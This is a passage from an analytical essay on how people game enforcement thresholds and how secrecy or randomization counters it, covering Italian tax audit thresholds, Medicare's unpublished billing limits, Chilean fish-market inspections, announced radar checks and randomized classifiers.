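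The sample may explain part of this, because it includes only firms that filed every year from 2007 to 2016, which were larger and more compliant than the rest. In 2007, 52% of them already met all the conditions the reward regime later set, compared with 37% of other firms. The method also assumes that sectors would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Declarations were fairly stable before sectors joined, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

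Other evidence shows that firms took advantage of protection when they had it. Until 2006, firms that kept full accounts were partly shielded, because a single year below the threshold was not enough to justify an audit. Using data on about 23,000 manufacturing firms in 2005, Santoro and Fiorio found that the shielded firms tended to declare less relative to their thresholds. The difference was not statistically significant in every version of the test, and they warn that their data cannot establish cause. Better evidence comes from the end of the shield. After the government repealed it, reported profits and turnover rose among the firms most likely to see the change as a higher risk of an audit, as Santoro (2017) found in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*

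### Changing the threshold instead of the revenue

The Sector Studies threshold depended on the inputs a firm reported, unlike the threshold in the optimal-audit theory, which a taxpayer's report cannot change. The firm could also try different figures in Gerico before filing.

Suppose the café with a presumed revenue of €100,000 wants to declare only €95,000. It can raise its declaration by €5,000 and, at a tax rate of 40%, pay €2,000 more tax. It can also leave out about €3,330 of ingredients, which lowers the threshold by €5,000 but raises its taxable profit by €3,330, adding about €1,330 in tax. Or it can leave out five tables, which lowers the threshold by the same amount and adds no tax.

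Di Gregorio and Paradisi point out that a firm is better off declaring extra revenue than understating a cost if the formula adds less than one euro of presumed revenue for each euro of that cost. This disincentive does not apply to understating tables, floor area or anything else that the firm cannot deduct from its profit.

Inspectors can count inputs such as tables, and the law allowed audits of inputs as well as revenue. But Santoro found that the authority audited almost no inputs until 2004. So a firm could understate its inputs with very little risk.

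In the official figures, the share of firms below their threshold fell from 51% in 1998 to 31% in 2004. If firms had achieved this by declaring more revenue and reporting their inputs honestly, average presumed revenue should have grown roughly with the economy. But among 1.5 million firms in the scheme from the start, it rose only from €125,529 in 1998 to €127,715 in 2001, less than 2% before adjusting for inflation. A 2004 Italian study cited by Santoro concluded that the business cycle could not explain such slow growth. Many tax practitioners also admitted to having "played with Gerico".

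This is strong evidence that some firms lowered their thresholds, but it doesn't show how many did. Others may have declared more revenue. The falling share of firms below the threshold is a poor measure of compliance because firms can change both their declared revenue and their threshold.

Trade associations had another way to influence the thresholds. Their representatives sat on the committee that assessed whether each formula fitted its sector, and advised on which data to collect. The committee's opinion was not binding, but by 2008 it had approved every formula. Many people therefore saw the Sector Studies as a political compromise as much as a method of choosing audits. The associations' knowledge of their sectors may have made the formulas more accurate, but the associations also had a reason to keep the thresholds low.

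Firms seem to have manipulated their inputs less under the reward regime. Their reported costs rose by about 2% in the first year after their sector joined and by 20.7% in the last, and their reported employment costs rose too. Firms hiding inputs to lower their thresholds would have reported less of both. Some may have exaggerated their costs to reduce taxable profit, but the formula limits this because higher costs also raise presumed revenue. The new tests of whether accounts were plausible may also have helped.

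### The scores that replaced the Sector Studies

Italy replaced the Sector Studies in all sectors from the 2018 tax year with "reliability indices" (*indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale*), which score each taxpayer from 1 to 10. Those with high scores get lighter checks. The rewards start at fixed scores, so firms still have thresholds to aim for. The score averages several indicators, including revenue and value added per worker, so a firm can look for the one that is easiest to improve.

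Di Gregorio and Paradisi see the same logic in this overhaul as in the reward regime, but they left its effects to later research, and their data end in 2016. Their results may not apply to the new scores. Under the Sector Studies, a firm that reported its inputs honestly could reach the audit threshold only by declaring more revenue, but a score made of several indicators may give it other ways to do so.

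## Medicare's unpublished billing limits

Italy told each small firm exactly how much revenue to declare to lower its audit risk. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, keeps some of its thresholds secret so that dishonest providers cannot bill right up to them.

In 2012, private contractors processed about 4.8 million Medicare claims each business day, and a clinician checked the medical record for fewer than one claim in 400, according to GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2012). Software handled almost all the rest. One of its checks is the Medically Unlikely Edit, an automatic limit on how many units of a service a provider can bill for one patient on one day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the limits.

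GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2013) gives the example of soft-tissue biopsies in the forearm or wrist, where the limit is five a day. The limit is a notch, because if a clinic bills six on one line of its claim, the software denies the whole line and not just the sixth biopsy. If each biopsy paid $100, the clinic would get $500 for billing five and nothing for billing six.

Some limits catch honest mistakes, such as typing 1,000 units instead of 100. They also restrict fraud. Unlike someone avoiding a cash report, a dishonest clinic wants the recorded amount to be large. A clinic that took two biopsies and knows the limit is five can bill for five and pass this check. CMS sets the limits high enough to cover what patients are likely to need in a day, so many claims could be inflated without exceeding them.

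### From secret limits to mostly published ones

The programme began in January 2007 with limits for about 2,600 billing codes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS Billing Edits to Reduce Payment Errors Posted Online*. All were confidential, and CMS told providers it could not release the limit for any particular code. But national healthcare organisations, which represent the people who send the bills, had reviewed the limits before they took effect, so quite a few outsiders knew them.

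Medicare had limits for about 9,700 codes by October 2008. In a letter to providers that September, CMS (2008) announced it would publish most limits of one, two or three units. It held back many limits of four or more because of concerns about fraud and abuse, along with a few lower ones it thought especially vulnerable. It asked the healthcare organisations to keep the unpublished numbers to themselves.

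CMS did not explain why it set the cutoff at three, but most low limits reveal little. Anyone can guess that the limit for removing an appendix is one. But a supplier couldn't work out from anatomy that the limit for some drug is 40 units. If most patients need ten, a dishonest supplier who learns the limit knows they can bill for another 30 without exceeding it.

In January 2013, Medicare had 20,750 published limits and 4,150 unpublished ones, so one in six was unpublished. The unpublished limits covered services and items that providers had billed fraudulently or abusively, including certain drugs and medical equipment. Some limits are still secret. CMS's *Medicare NCCI Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)*, a web page last changed in May 2026, describes them as "not releasable", and CMS's *Medicare National Correct Coding Initiative Correspondence Language Manual* (2026) forbids contractors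 to share any information about them. *Top Provider Questions*, a list of common queries from the contractor CGS, includes how to find a limit that isn't on the public list and answers that it is confidential.

### What GAO found above the secret limits

For its 2013 report, GAO obtained the unpublished limits from CMS and compared them with every claim Medicare paid in 2011 to doctors, laboratories, equipment suppliers and other providers outside hospitals. Medicare paid $23.9 billion for 1,845 types of service with unpublished limits. About $14 million of that, or 0.06%, was for units above the limit on claims that gave no reason for the excess.

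Even the $14 million overstates the excess. When a day's total was over the limit, GAO counted the payment for every unit that day, because Medicare's policy is to deny them all. If a clinic received $600 for six biopsies, the whole $600 counted, although only one biopsy was over the limit.

The 100 providers with the most money above the limits received nearly 44% of all money paid above them, an average of about $62,000 each, but only about 1% of all payments for these services. About a quarter of the 100 were clinical laboratories or equipment suppliers, both of which have a record of fraudulent billing, but GAO did not establish that any of the 100 had billed improperly. Payments above the limits were only about 3% of what these providers received for the services, so even they stayed within the limits most of the time.

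The 0.06% does not prove that secrecy works, partly because the limits were generous. The contractor that develops them told GAO that it generally set them high to avoid denying necessary care, so few honest claims would have exceeded them whether or not suppliers knew them. GAO also looked only at payments, so its figures exclude attempts in which a supplier guessed too high on a single line and the software denied it.

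More importantly, secrecy is meant to stop providers from padding their bills up to the limit. The 99.9% of payments that GAO found within bounds include any padded bills at or below the limit. Testing whether secrecy deterred padding would require looking for bunching at the limits and comparing secret limits with published ones. GAO's report gives the amount of money over the limits but not the distribution of claims below them.

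Medicare paid $8.6 million above published limits in 2010, but that figure doesn't help much because GAO gives no total spending to compare it with. Services with published and unpublished limits also differed from the start, because CMS kept limits secret for the services it trusted least. A better test would follow the same service before and after its limit became public. CMS published thousands of limits at once in October 2008, but limits of one to three units left little room for detectable padding.

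### Splitting a bill across lines

All of the $14 million got through because the software checked each line of a claim separately, although CMS had designed the limits as daily totals. This flaw was unrelated to the limits' secrecy. A clinic that billed six biopsies on one line was paid nothing, while one that billed three on each of two lines was paid $600. Splitting the biopsies between two claims had the same effect.

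A provider did not need to know the limit to get around it, because a line with a single unit would pass whatever the limit was. Keeping a threshold secret does not protect against splitting when people can make the pieces as small as they like and the monitor never adds them up.

GAO's 2012 report measured the effect for published limits, using a 5% sample of 2010 claims scaled up to the whole programme. GAO found about $400,000 in payments above the limits when it checked line by line, as the software did. It found $8.6 million when it added up each provider's units for the same patient and day, so the software's method missed about 95% of the money.

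Some of these providers were probably honest. CMS tells providers to put necessary extra units on separate lines with a modifier, a short code that explains the repetition. For example, a surgeon who operates on both knees can mark one "right" and the other "left". GAO counted only payments for claims without a modifier that might explain the extra units.

But a missing modifier is weak evidence of wrongdoing when the limit is secret. CMS officials told GAO that providers may not know a service has a limit, so they may not think to add a modifier. For the same reason, CMS did not expect its contractors to check for modifiers on these services. Keeping the limits secret made it harder to distinguish providers who had a good reason for the extra units from those who did not.

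Nobody routinely checked which providers exceeded the unpublished limits. GAO gave each contractor it interviewed a list of ten providers in its area that had received at least $3,000 in payments above the limits. One contractor was already reviewing one provider on its list because of a fraud referral about something else, and the other contractors were not reviewing any.

Some contractors had closed the gap locally by setting their own limits on the total across lines for services they thought providers were overusing. For 13 services where the local limit was also stricter than the unpublished national one, GAO estimated that using the local limits everywhere would have saved another $7.8 million in 2011. The contractors told GAO that CMS had never asked for information about these limits.

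### Adding up the day

In April 2013 CMS began converting some limits into daily limits. For these limits, the software adds up the units of a service that one provider bills for one patient on one day and compares the total with the limit. This is an aggregation rule, like the one that adds up a bank customer's cash over a business day. CMS's *Revised Modification to the Medically Unlikely Edit (MUE) Program* (2014) describes three types of limit.

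| Type of limit | What the software compares with it | Can the contractor pay for more on appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim line | Each line separately | Yes, if the extra units were correct and necessary |
| Per day, based on policy | The day's total | No |
| Per day, based on clinical benchmarks | The day's total | Yes, if the extra units were correct and necessary |

With a daily limit of five, two lines of three biopsies on the same claim pay nothing, the same as one line of six. Splitting across claims still has a small advantage. According to CMS's *Medicare NCCI FAQ Library*, when the total exceeds the limit, the software denies the units on the current claim. A clinic that bills five biopsies and later sends a second claim for one more should therefore avoid the notch and keep its $500, but it can't get paid for the sixth biopsy this way.

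The rule covers only one provider and one day, so a supplier can still spread boxes of test strips over several days. This is presumably why some of the contractors' local limits covered a month.

CMS officials told GAO in 2013 that they would probably not convert some of the secret limits, such as those for drugs and equipment, to daily totals, because neither anatomy nor any other clear restriction determined the right number. These services were among those where CMS was most worried about fraud. GAO wanted every limit to apply to the daily total. CMS later reviewed all the limits, published and unpublished, and turned some of the contractors' local limits into secret national ones. By July 2018 it had also ordered contractors to review providers who billed above the limits, and GAO closed its recommendations.

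Medicaid is the health insurance programme that states run with federal money for people with low incomes. Unlike Medicare, it publishes all of its active limits and still checks them line by line, according to CMS's *Medicaid NCCI FAQ Library*. Doctors can therefore look up the reason for a denial, but dishonest ones can also look up how much they can bill on each line without exceeding the limit.

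### How much secrecy can achieve

Once the software adds up the lines, hiding the limit can make a real difference. Suppose a supplier delivers ten units of something that pays $10 a unit, and the daily limit is 40. If the limit is public, the supplier can bill 40 units and collect $400, of which $300 is for units that nobody received. If it is secret, the supplier has to guess. Say the supplier thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. A bill for x units then gets through with probability (50 − x)/40, and on average it brings in

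10x × (50 − x)/40 dollars.

This is highest at 25 units. The supplier pads the bill by 15 units instead of 30, so secrecy halves the fraud in this example. The calculation leaves out fear of prosecution, which would lower the padding in both cases.

The result depends on the rule that the software refuses the whole line if it is even one unit over the limit. If the software paid for everything up to the limit and refused only the excess, the supplier could bill 50 units every time and collect the maximum without knowing the limit.

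A supplier that guesses the limit wrong may still recover part of the payment for the denied line. *Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)* (2026), a page from the contractor PDAC, explains that a provider who finds a clerical error can have a denied claim reopened if the correct number of units is below the limit. A supplier whose bill for 45 units is denied could claim a typing mistake and ask to be paid for the ten. Repeated corrections might attract attention, but only if someone tracks them.

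Each decision on a claim also reveals something about the limit. If Medicare pays for five units and denies six, the limit is five. An honest clinic may learn this by accident, and a company that handles billing for hundreds of clinics could learn many limits from its ordinary work. Anyone willing to experiment could learn them faster. Reopening a claim reveals a little more, since the contractor's answer shows whether the corrected number is below the limit.

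CMS updates the limits every quarter, so this knowledge can go out of date. In April 2026, for example, it cut the published limit for obesity counselling from two 15-minute units a day to one, as Revenue Cycle Advisor's *April 2026 NCCI edit files now available* (2026) reported. But if a limit stays the same for years, the people who bill most often probably learn it, and they include those with the most to gain from knowing it.

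### Honest providers and fair notice

An honest provider can bill correctly for what it did without knowing the limit, but it may need the number to plan. A clinic about to give a patient an unusually large dose of a drug cannot tell whether Medicare will pay automatically or deny the whole amount. If it knew that the dose was over the limit, it could prepare the records for an appeal. The clinic also bears the loss if the appeal fails, because under CMS's *Update to Several Sections of the Internet-Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04* (2026), it may not charge the patient for units denied because of a limit.

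Keeping limits secret also makes it harder for outsiders to correct them. CMS normally sends proposed limits to the American Medical Association and specialist societies for comment, but GAO found in 2013 that it did not do this with the unpublished ones. A provider can ask CMS to change any limit, but the request should propose an alternative number and give reasons for it, which is hard without knowing the current number. CMS has had to correct limits, raising some of its early ones and lowering others after checking them against six months of claims.

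CMS could let the specialist societies review secret limits in confidence, as it did in the programme's first years. That would catch some mistakes, but it would also reveal the limits to organisations whose members send the bills.

The legal objection is that unpublished limits deny clinics fair notice, the principle in American law that the government should not penalise people for breaking a rule they had no way of knowing. A clinic that loses $600 for exceeding an unpublished limit can argue that Medicare violated this principle.

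The reply is that the clinic has to follow a different rule, which is public and requires providers to bill only for services that were necessary and correctly coded. On this view, the limit only determines which claims need more evidence before Medicare pays, and a denied provider can appeal. CMS also warns that staying within a limit does not protect a claim from review. The contractor can pay for the extra units under two of the three types of limit. It cannot do so under the third, the daily limit based on policy, but that limit typically comes from anatomy or the wording of a billing code, so a provider could often work it out even if it is unpublished.

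This answer works well for an expensive drug but poorly for a small bill. If an appeal takes an hour of staff time, few clinics will appeal a denied $60 charge, so the secret limit has the same effect as a rule. Appeals and corrections do matter for larger sums. In fiscal year 2010, contractors reversed $239 million in denials from all of their prepayment checks, and the checks saved Medicare at least $1.76 billion after those reversals. GAO does not say how much of either figure came from these limits.

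## Unpredictable inspections in Chile's fish markets and the theory of random enforcement

Inspectors can change their timetable every week, whereas a secret Medicare limit can stay the same for years. In September 2015, Chile's fisheries service, Sernapesca, took part in a randomized trial in which it inspected some fish markets on fixed days and others on unpredictable days. Vendors can get around a fixed timetable by moving illegal sales to days when no inspector comes, which is similar to gaming a fixed threshold, although the trial did not involve one.

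Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. Small boats catch most of the hake at night and land it at villages scattered along the coast, which makes the fishermen hard to police, so Sernapesca decided to inspect the street markets instead. Vendors travel between markets in groups, selling, for example, at one on Sundays and Wednesdays and at another on Tuesdays and Fridays. If inspectors found illegal hake, they could confiscate it and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

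Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied all 106 groups of vendors in five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. They randomly assigned 83 groups to inspections and left 23 without. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a consistent timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and the other 44 on days that the researchers varied from week to week. Separately, 49 of the 83 groups had one visit a week and 34 had two. The inspectors did not know about the study and followed instructions on where to go.

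### Measuring illegal sales

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak could not rely on vendors to admit to illegal sales, so they trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, like the typical customer. The shoppers made about 900 visits during the ban and asked for hake even when a stall had none on display. They recorded whether they could buy it, but not how much the stall had, because an ordinary customer would not ask about that.

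The shoppers found that some vendors kept hake in coolers behind their price boards. Others put it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban, though many vendors assured the shoppers that their "frozen" fish was really fresh. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points relative to markets with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. When hidden and "frozen" hake are included, the reduction falls to 13 points and is no longer statistically significant, so counting only the fish on display would overstate the effect of inspections.

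The table gives the reductions for hake in any form. Half of the inspected groups also had the consumer campaign, which did not measurably change the effect of inspections.

| Treatment | Reduction (percentage points) | Standard error | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections on a fixed timetable | 6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Two inspections a week | 7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
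| One inspection a week | 16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |
| Consumer campaign only | 13.1 | 7.4 | $4.98 |

The advantage of unpredictable inspections is fairly well established. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 4% of the time. Unpredictable inspections cost Sernapesca about 10% more than predictable ones because inspectors had to be available on more days, but the cost per hake saved was a third as high.

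The other comparison got more attention because, surprisingly, doubling the number of inspections seemed to make them less effective. But a gap this large would appear by chance 28% of the time. The trial offers little evidence that the second weekly visit did harm, and no sign that it was worth paying for.

### What the vendors learned

After inspections began, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. In inspected markets, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it from hiding. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks, and after a fourth inspection almost all did. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" fish.

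Vendors also moved their sales. The same vendor was more likely to offer hake at markets and on weekdays with no past inspections. In the second half of the month, vendors who had seen inspectors at several markets on different weekdays cut their sales by 9 points more than vendors who had always seen them at the same market on the same weekday. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for its own convenience.

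Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the adaptation with a model in which each inspection has two opposite effects on a vendor, who comes to expect more inspections but also learns how inspectors search. Suppose a vendor can make $20 a day by selling hake, and inspectors come one day in five. Selling openly brings an expected fine of $40 a day, so the vendor stops. After a few visits, the vendor learns that hiding the fish avoids the fine 60% of the time and costs $2 a day in lost sales. The expected fine falls to $16 a day, so selling hake becomes profitable again, at $2 a day.

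In this model, frequent inspections can be less effective than infrequent ones for a while because vendors learn the tricks sooner. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulation, frequent inspections become more effective again once vendors have learned all they can. A trial that lasted one month cannot show whether this happens in practice.

For the consumer campaign, Sernapesca sent letters to some 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. The campaign reduced hake sales about as much as inspections did, although this result also falls just short of statistical significance. Vendors in areas with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any hake, since neither trick helps sell fish to people who don't want it. Shoppers in these areas reported buying hake less than half as often as shoppers elsewhere, but some may have been embarrassed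 to admit it.

Chile expanded the campaign the following year and later ran similar ones for three other species. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, Sernapesca also made its inspections less predictable and aimed them at the most important markets.

### When to tell drivers where the police are

Unpredictability works only if people think an inspection is likely enough to worry about. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, the working paper behind an article published in 2006, asks when the police should keep their positions secret. There are Z roads and G patrols, and each patrol catches everyone who speeds on its road. Speeding on a road is worth V to a driver and the fine is K. If the positions are secret, drivers speed everywhere when

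K × G / Z < V

and nowhere when the expected fine on the left is larger than V. If the police announce their positions, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled roads and speed on all the others, provided that K is larger than V.

For example, if there are ten roads, drivers gain 30 from speeding and the fine is 100, then two secret patrols make the expected fine on each road 100 × 2/10 = 20, and drivers speed on all ten. Announcing where the patrols are would stop speeding on two roads. With four secret patrols, the expected fine is 40 and nobody speeds, whereas announcing their locations would stop speeding on only four roads. The better policy switches from announcing to secrecy at three patrols, where the expected fine equals the gain from speeding.

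The police could do better still with two patrols by naming six roads without saying which two they will patrol. The expected fine on each road is 100 × 2/6, or about 33, which is enough to deter violations on all of them. Lazear allows for partial announcements like this in a fuller version of the model. He notes that the California Highway Patrol made one before the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, when it said it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

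A tax authority also has to consider how much money its audits raise. Suppose a tax return has ten items with €30 of tax due on each, and anyone who gets caught cheating pays €100 per item, including the tax. If the authority audits two items in secret, the taxpayer cheats on all ten and pays €200. If it announces the two items, the taxpayer reports them honestly, cheats on the other eight and pays €60. Announcing the audits therefore reduces both cheating and tax revenue. In Italy, audits were also rare, but publishing the thresholds seems to have raised the revenue that firms declared.

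Lazear's condition suggests that Chile had enough inspectors for secret inspection schedules to deter vendors. A vendor who earns $100 a week over four market days makes $25 a day. One unpredictable visit a week gives a 25% chance of an inspection each market day. If inspectors fine everyone who sells hake, the expected fine is $50 a day, twice what the vendor earns from all fish, so a single weekly visit should have ended the trade. It continued, partly because vendors, unlike the speeding drivers in Lazear's model, could often escape a fine even when an inspector came.

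### Announced crackdowns on Belgian roads

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) studies the same question when people differ in how tempted they are. In its simplest example, 50 out of 100 people would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 tempted people commit a crime. But if half of each kind have brown eyes, the police can announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The 25 tempted people with brown eyes then obey the law, and the number of crimes falls to 25.

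The crackdown works even though eye colour is unrelated to crime, because a 50% chance of a check deters nobody and a 100% chance deters everybody, so checks at the 50% level are wasted. If each increase in the chance of a check deterred fewer people than the one before, the police would do best to check everyone equally. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd prove that the police almost never need more than two levels of checking, whatever the mix of people. They also criticise Lazear's scheme for leaving the remaining roads unpatrolled, since a small risk of a check there would usually deter a few drivers.

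It must also be hard for people to switch groups. People can't easily change their eye colour, but Chilean vendors were already going to another market two days later, and some customers of the San Diego cheque-cashing shop could avoid FinCEN's $200 threshold with a five-minute drive. Announcing a crackdown in either place would mostly lead people to go elsewhere.

The Belgian province of East Flanders had better conditions for a crackdown. Between 2000 and 2003, police there announced some of their radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. They named a stretch of road 30 to 40 kilometres long and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the exact position of the radar. A driver who slowed down by 20 kilometres an hour lost about three minutes on such a stretch, and the alternative route was a country road with traffic lights.

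During an announced check, a driver had a 20% to 24% chance of passing a working radar, compared with 1% or 2% at other times. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5% to 16% on one motorway, 8% to 19% on another and 2% to 9% on a short road to the port of Ghent. The ranges come from different statistical models. Even on the highest estimate, more than four in five speeders kept speeding, although the risk of detection had risen more than tenfold. Some of them had probably not heard the announcement.

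These estimates show that announced checks deter some speeding, but not that they deter more than the same number of secret checks would. That depends on how drivers would respond to intermediate levels of risk, which the police never tried. How the police used a bigger budget gives the theory some indirect support. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets they issued more than doubled. They made about five times as many announcements but kept the intensity of each check roughly the same, which is optimal under the theory. But they might just have repeated a routine they already knew.

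### Drawing the threshold by lot

The Belgian police published a stretch of road and kept the radar's position secret. A monitor can do the same with a number, by publishing a range and drawing the threshold from it. Suppose the threshold for reporting a cash deposit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $20,000. The bank then reports a deposit of x dollars with probability x/20,000. If a report costs the depositor K, the expected cost is

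K × x / 20,000.

To a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, this is the same as a graded response that imposes that amount every time. A monitor can imitate other graded responses that rise from zero to K by making the threshold more likely to fall where the response should rise faster. People who dislike risk will be more cautious under the random threshold than under the equivalent graded response.

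Random selection is useful mainly when a response has no intermediate levels. A tax can rise by one cent, but a bank either reports a deposit or doesn't. The bank can only create a middle level by reporting some deposits of a given size, such as half of them, chosen at random.

With this range, the bank has a 50% chance of reporting a single $10,000 deposit. If the depositor splits the money, the chance of a report depends on whether the bank draws one threshold for all the pieces or a new one for each.

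| How the depositor pays in $10,000 | Chance of at least one report, one draw for all | Chance of at least one report, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit of $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten deposits of $1,000 | 5% | 40% |
| One hundred deposits of $100 | 0.5% | 39% |

If the threshold is drawn once, there is a 5% chance that it falls below $1,000 and all ten $1,000 deposits are reported. Otherwise, none are. If it is drawn separately for each deposit, each has a 95% chance of going unreported, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Splitting the money into still smaller deposits barely lowers the chance of at least one report, which never falls below 39%.

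The average number of reports is one half in every cell of the table, so someone who pays K for each report gains nothing by splitting. With one draw, for example, ten deposits bring a 5% chance of ten reports. But a money launderer may care much more about the first report than about the next nine, since one may be enough to interest an investigator. Splitting then helps the launderer greatly if there is a single draw, but only modestly if the draws are separate.

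The one report that separate draws produce may cover only $1,000 of the $10,000, so an investigator learns less from it. Banks would also have to report one in twenty of all $1,000 deposits, nearly all of them innocent. Applying an aggregation rule before making a single draw would restore the 50% chance for any deposits the rule covers. The bank must also draw again regularly, or the random threshold becomes a fixed but hidden one.

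### Random speed limits

Most arguments for random enforcement start from a shortage of inspectors, but *Speed limits* (Jelnov and Klunover, 2021) finds a reason for it even when the police can catch every speeder at no cost. In the paper's model, the fine is the same however far a driver exceeds the limit, and the authority cannot tell which drivers gain most from speed. If it sets a low limit, those drivers ignore it, pay the fine and go as fast as they can. If it sets a limit high enough that even they obey it, everyone else drives faster than necessary.

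In one example, speeds range from 0 to 100 and the fine for speeding is 5. A speed of x is worth √x to the 60% of drivers who are ordinary and 2√x to the 40% who are keen. An ordinary driver gets 10 − 5 = 5 from driving at 100 and paying the fine, so will obey any limit of 25 or more. A keen driver gets 20 − 5 = 15, so will obey only limits of 56.25 or more.

| Speed limit | Ordinary drivers | Keen drivers | Average speed |
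|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 55 |
| 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 36 (60% chance) or 81 (40% chance) | 36 | 81 | 54 |

In the last row, drivers choose their speed before the authority draws the limit. Someone who drives at 81 has a 60% chance of paying the fine, an expected cost of 3. An ordinary driver gets 9 − 3 = 6 at that speed, the same as from driving at 36 with no risk of a fine. A keen driver gets 18 − 3 = 15, the same as from driving at 100 and paying the fine for certain. If drivers choose the lower speed when two speeds are equally good for them, the random limit reduces the average speed to 54.

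That is less than 2% better than the best fixed limit. Jelnov and Klunover prove that the best random scheme beats every fixed limit if ordinary drivers are common enough and the top speed is high enough, but they do not prove that the gain will be large. Drivers also still bunch under the random limit, in two groups at 36 and 81.

A guaranteed fine of 3 for exceeding 36, rising to 5 for exceeding 81, would produce the same speeds without a lottery. Jelnov and Klunover accept that a schedule of fines could achieve a similar result, but argue that police can easily vary how often they collect an existing fine, whereas changing the fines may need new legislation. They also cite evidence that people may treat a small fine as a price and break the rule more often. These practical reasons for preferring a random limit would matter little where the authority can set its own charges.

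### Randomized classifiers

Software often bases a decision on many measurements, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history. In the standard model of strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, the designer first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Those people then change their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. The designer wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

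A fixed rule can sometimes counter gaming by setting its threshold above the score that makes someone qualified. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives an example in which scores run from 1 to 100 and people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point costs a third. With a threshold of 50, people with true scores of 48 and 49 would raise their scores and get in. A threshold of 52 keeps them out, because going from 49 to 52 would cost as much as acceptance is worth. The higher threshold classifies everyone correctly, but qualified people with true scores of 50 and 51 have to raise their scores to be accepted.

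Randomizing helps when the designer cannot raise the threshold far enough. In another example from the same paper, there are only two scores. Half of the people have the high score and are qualified, and half have the low score and are not. The burden of moving from low to high is half the value of being accepted. If a fixed rule accepts only high scores, everyone with a low score moves up and gets in. Rejecting everybody is no better, so no fixed rule is right more than 50% of the time. If the designer instead accepts everyone with a high score and a random half of those with a low score, moving up would raise a person's chance from 50% to 100%. That gain only equals the burden of moving, so nobody moves. The rule is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, or 75% of the time.

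The same paper proves a more general result for designers who also count the money that qualified people waste on improving their scores. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, one of the best rules is randomized and gives nobody a reason to change their score. The chance of acceptance rises so slowly with the score that an extra point is never worth its cost. This is the same idea as making the range of a random threshold wider than K/c. The cheaper it is to change the score, the more slowly the chance must rise, and the more people the rule misclassifies.

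*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* points out that the best randomized rule can never be worse than the best fixed one, because a randomized rule can be set to choose the same fixed rule every time. The paper measures the possible improvement using pairs of decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The software picks one of the two trees at random for each person. The best pair was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 15 percentage points on house price data, 8 on consumer credit data and 13 on card fraud data.

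Those are the largest gains across the levels of difficulty tested, and they appear only when changing the data is moderately hard. When it is very hard, nobody does it and a single tree works well. If it is very easy, people can satisfy both trees at once, and neither method does better than chance. Using more than two trees added little. The experiments used simulated people who respond perfectly to the rule, so real gains could be smaller.

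The gains in these experiments are a poor guide to what a bank could achieve by randomizing its reporting threshold. Two trees can have different requirements, such as a higher income in one and fewer debts in the other, so someone who fakes only one of these is accepted only half the time. But a deposit of $8,000 goes unreported whether the threshold is $8,000 or $12,000.

The experiments support randomizing rather than relying on secrecy. In the card fraud data, hiding a single tree at first worked at least as well as the published lottery. The simulated people then shared the results of their applications, with 5% of the reports wrong, and within 100 shared results they had learned enough about the hidden tree to push its accuracy below the lottery's. Sharing results did not have the same effect on the lottery, because nobody can work out in advance which tree the software will pick.

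### Objections to a lottery

Under a random threshold, the bank may report one customer's $10,000 deposit and not the next customer's. In some settings, the law requires identical decisions for applicants with identical data. Defenders of random thresholds can answer that a fixed threshold also treats near-identical people very differently, since one dollar decides whether a bank reports a customer. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* adds that a fixed rule strict enough to discourage gaming turns away some deserving people, often those least able to game it. The objection about fair notice also applies less to a published lottery than to Medicare's secret limits.

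This defence is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Most people accept that chance plays a part in who gets a tax inspection, because an honest person loses only some time. It is harder to tell a clinic that Medicare will not pay for a treatment because of an unlucky draw, when it paid for the same treatment yesterday.

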